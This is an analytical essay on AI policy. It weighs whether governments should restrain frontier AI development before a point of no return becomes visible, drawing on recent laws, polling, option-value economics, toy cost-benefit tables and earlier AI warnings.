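Wider international efforts have made no more progress. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts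 about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The White House has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord mentions possible future laws, but for now the companies police themselves.

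American states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens this to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws would help a government notice a model becoming dangerous, but none limits how fast a company may improve its models.

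### Economic dependence and public concern

As more people and businesses rely on AI, restricting it further becomes more expensive, which may discourage politicians from acting. But the public is also worried about AI, and politicians may lose support if they do nothing.

The American economy as a whole so far depends only modestly on AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. Demand for AI is rising much faster than the supply of computing power, according to a May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's work on scaling.

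Much larger sums depend on investors' expectations. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

A limit on training would hurt investors in AI more than businesses that use it. Under the draft treaty, a business that uses AI for its accounts or customer service could keep the model it has. Investors who bought shares expecting much better models would lose a large part of what they paid for, and so would pension funds that own the same shares. For now, most of the economic resistance to a slowdown is likely to come from companies and investors, who are few but well organised. That resistance would spread if millions of people came to expect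 each new model to cure diseases or make their work easier.

Public opinion in the United States currently favours slower AI development. In a poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In September, 73% told another pollster they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

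These answers are weaker evidence of support for a treaty than they seem. The questions did not cover whether people would accept foreign inspectors in American data centres, lower share prices or the risk of China cheating. People can also worry about AI because of their jobs, electricity bills or children's use of chatbots, and a law that dealt with those problems might do nothing to slow frontier training.

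The November 2026 midterm elections suggest that concern about AI can at least compete with the industry's money. Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide many races, but the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour safety rules did well. The article describes strong AI legislation as much more likely as a result, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

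Congress could require outside evaluators in every American frontier company, make chipmakers build location reporting into new chips, and fund research on monitoring, all without China's agreement. It could also slow American companies without a matching Chinese slowdown, but a Chinese company might then catch up within months. Even if the United States and China both stopped development, Scher and colleagues think a developer in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years unless the two governments also enforced the halt elsewhere.

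## Whether to act before the point of no return is visible

Congress could act without waiting for China, but politicians usually want to see a danger before they try to prevent it. Barnett thinks that with AI they may see it too late. He admits nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, or how to measure whether it could produce a dangerous successor. Because governments may not learn where a threshold was until they have crossed it, he wants them to act early.

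Anthropic's experience supports him. In late 2026, Anthropic and a METR researcher disagreed about whether the company had crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. A government watching from outside would find it even harder to tell.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Barnett wants to preserve what economists call option value, the value of being able to decide later, when one knows more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper that year, developed the idea for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. The OECD gives three conditions for it: the future is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and people can learn more before committing.

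A small example follows the two-period model that Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out. Suppose a government can dam a valley this year or next. Next year it will learn whether the dam is worth 10 or −8, after allowing for the loss of the valley, and both are equally likely. If it expected to learn nothing, it would go by the average, which is 1, and build. If it waits for the answer, it builds only in the good case, which gives an average of 5. The option value is the difference:

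option value = 5 − 1 = 4

Building this year would bring an extra year of electricity, so the government should wait unless that electricity is worth more than 4. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) stresses that an irreversible action can still be the right one. Irreversibility reduces the benefit of going ahead, and people then have to compare the remaining benefit with the cost.

Training a catastrophically dangerous model is like building the dam, because nobody can reliably undo it. But the case for waiting is weaker if people can learn only by going ahead. A biologist can study the valley's plants without a dam, while an oil company may have to drill for oil to find out whether there is any. Amodei had doubts about a pause in 2023 for this reason. Fisher and Hanemann ask how much development the learning requires, since a few exploratory wells may be enough. Likewise, a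 developer could study one dangerous model in isolation without publishing it, though Barnett would consider even one too many.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, applies this reasoning to the use of AI. To illustrate his model with invented numbers, suppose a year of using a product is worth 1 if harmless and −2 if harmful, the chance of harm is 40%, and people can find out whether it is harmful only by using it. One year of use loses 0.2 on average. If people can stop after a year, they gain 0.4 on average over two years, because they continue only if the product proves harmless. If they can't stop, they lose 0.4 on average and would do better not to start.

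*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) favours gradual adoption. In its model, society learns about the risks over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans's argument, which mostly concerns harms such as job losses and misinformation, is a good reason to let people try chatbots. It is a poor reason to publish a model that might help design pathogens, because no government could withdraw the model if it proved harmful.

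### A toy decision

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and passing the point of no return costs 100. If governments wait, there is a chance p that they pass it without seeing it. If they take the precaution, there is a chance q that it saves them from doing so. Acting early pays when

100 × p × q > 1

The table shows the average net gain from acting early.

| Chance of passing unseen (p) | Precaution works 10% of the time | 50% of the time | 90% of the time |
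|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 5% | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 1 | 9 | 17 |

If a clear warning always came in time, p would be zero and governments could safely wait, so Barnett's case depends on his claim that the thresholds are invisible. He gives no value for p, but if the precaution works half the time, p only has to be above 2% to justify it.

For human extinction, a ratio of 100 to 1 is much too low. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth more to a person than a year's GDP per head. At that rate, a precaution costing 1% of one year's GDP is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP every year to reduce the risk from AI is justified, even if future generations count for nothing.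 However, stakes this large can justify almost any precaution that might work, so they do little to help governments choose between precautions.

How likely a precaution is to work matters more, and for a slowdown that depends on what researchers do with the extra time. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that must keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling. The company must also reach each level of capability no more than a year late, so that a rival does not overtake it. His numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress.

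Without new safety research, the final model in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Even if the company used all its computing power for safety, each halving of the danger would take 2.9 months, and getting below the ceiling would take at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is only half as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

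Gan also examines a plan in which the company does safety research first and then develops its models at the usual pace. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet both limits, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so these figures show only what a delay might achieve.

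### When the precaution is also irreversible

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) points out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversible loss. Pollution may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act before all the facts are in, but a power company cannot get back the money it spends on cleaning its smoke, which is a reason to wait. In Pindyck's basic model, the more uncertain the future harm is, the worse it has to be before it makes sense to act. The economist Charles Sims writes that the irreversible cost of a policy often matters more than the irreversible damage to the environment.

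Suppose the precaution in the toy decision also has a chance r of causing a permanent loss L. Acting early now pays only when

100 × p × q > 1 + r × L

If p is 5% and q is 50%, the left side is 2.5, so a precaution whose only downside is a loss of 1 is worth taking. If it also has a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of 50, the right side rises to 6 and the precaution is no longer worth taking.

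Delaying superintelligence could mean permanently losing some of its benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. If success raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, building superintelligence at once would lengthen the average life unless the chance of it killing everyone were above 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The calculation counts only people alive now, and anyone who also cares about future generations should accept much less risk.

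When Bostrom allows for safety research during a delay, he finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many of the cases he models, he recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which is nearly the opposite of Barnett's advice.

Governments might also keep the powers they acquire. Enforcing a pause could require a strong control apparatus, which Bostrom fears would push society in a totalitarian direction. He also warns that a short pause could become a permanent ban, and that an exemption for national security would shift AI to military control, with less democratic oversight. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped expand surveillance by the FBI.

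Governments sometimes give up such powers, as they did with encryption, and a legislature can repeal a law. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long halt with intrusive enforcement than against a rule requiring companies to report what their models can do.

### Earlier warnings

People have warned before that AI was becoming too dangerous to release or that time was running out. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two young researchers had published a replica.

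OpenAI had warned that misuse was possible without predicting that it would happen by a certain date, so the outcome doesn't prove the warning was a false alarm. We can't tell from it whether the delay prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent. But the episode shows that one company's delay may not last long when others can build the same thing.

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted companies and independent experts to use the time to agree on safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Gans writes in *The right way to regulate AI* (Oman Observer, 2024) that no noticeable pause followed, and that nobody had yet released a system significantly more powerful than GPT-4.

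The letter did not predict a catastrophe within six months, so the absence of one does not refute it. Public releases barely advanced for longer than the signatories had asked, but companies kept training models, which was what the signatories wanted them to stop.

A third warning, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* of 31 October 2024, urged governments to act within eighteen months because the window for preventing risks in advance was "closing fast". It repeated a forecast from about a year earlier that AI might pose real risks in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years.

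The forecast about hacking was roughly right. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, about two and a half years after making the forecast and three weeks before the eighteen months ran out. The forecast about weapons is harder to judge. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei still wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow".

When the deadline passed, California had a transparency law in force, but Congress had not passed a comparable one. About four months later Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and it was no longer possible to keep that level of hacking ability from most people. Faster American legislation would probably not have stopped Z.ai, which is based in Beijing. Other chances to prevent a catastrophe remained after the deadline, because most AI chips are still in large data centres that governments can find.

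A deadline that passes without incident is weak evidence that there was no danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a point of no return exists and that, if it does, the world has a 10% chance of passing it each year. If passing it would be obvious at once, a year with no sign of this lowers the probability that it exists from 50% to 47%, and five such years lower it to 37%. If nobody would notice, the probability stays at 50%.

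An expired deadline is also a poor reason to give up, because the date was a guess. People who repeatedly name dates that pass without incident should still lose some credibility as forecasters. Bostrom warns that if people ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, they will take later warnings less seriously. He also thinks pausing too early could make people less willing to pause when it would help.

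### Cheap measures and costly ones

When nobody knows where the threshold is, it makes sense to start with precautions that are worthwhile even if the danger is small. The table below compares two policies, using invented numbers and the same loss of 100 for passing the point of no return. Reporting and chip tracking together cost 0.1 and work 10% of the time. A worldwide halt costs 10, works 60% of the time and causes permanent losses averaging another 10.

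| Chance of passing unseen (p) | Net gain from reporting and tracking | Net gain from a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | −18.8 |
| 10% | 0.9 | −14 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 10 |

On these numbers, reporting and tracking are worthwhile for anyone who puts p above 1%, while a halt is worthwhile only for someone who puts it above 33%. The comparison probably understates the value of reporting and tracking, because they would also make a later halt easier to enforce and might reveal a threshold in time to act.

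Barnett's recommendations are mostly of this kind, and he writes that they do not amount to a halt. He would have companies report safety incidents and chip stocks as well as capabilities. As a further option, he suggests permanent inspectors inside AI companies, like those at American nuclear plants.

Amodei says Anthropic at first supported transparency laws because detailed rules written before the risks were clear might have missed the real dangers. He now considers such laws "not enough". He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government to be able to block a release. Barnett could reply that blocking a release is too late if training the model was the decisive step.

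According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project went much further in July 2026, proposing that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Its plan also includes the less demanding step of having companies be open about everything except their model weights.

| Measure | Who can accept it | Who objects, or would probably object |
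|---|---|---|
| Reporting and audits | Barnett, Toner, Amodei, Kapoor and Narayanan | Few in this dispute |
| Tracking chips | Barnett, and Toner as a way to verify agreements between states | Kapoor and Narayanan, if it led to wider controls |
| Government power to block a release | Amodei | Kapoor and Narayanan |
| A verified slowdown lasting years | The AI Futures Project, and Amodei if each side can check the other | Kapoor and Narayanan |
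| A halt to large training runs | Scher and colleagues now, and Barnett if governments judge the danger great enough | Amodei, Kapoor and Narayanan |

Agreement on the first row has not led to a law. Kapoor and Narayanan note that people on both sides support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but when they wrote their essay, the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of these measures.

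Measures that preserve the option to restrain AI don't settle when governments should use it. Barnett says they should do so before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. Governments could commit in advance, as Anthropic did in 2023 with a policy that requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a defined level of capability. Such a commitment works only if people can tell when a model has reached that level, so governments would need outside evaluators and an agreed rule for what to do when the evaluators and the company disagree.
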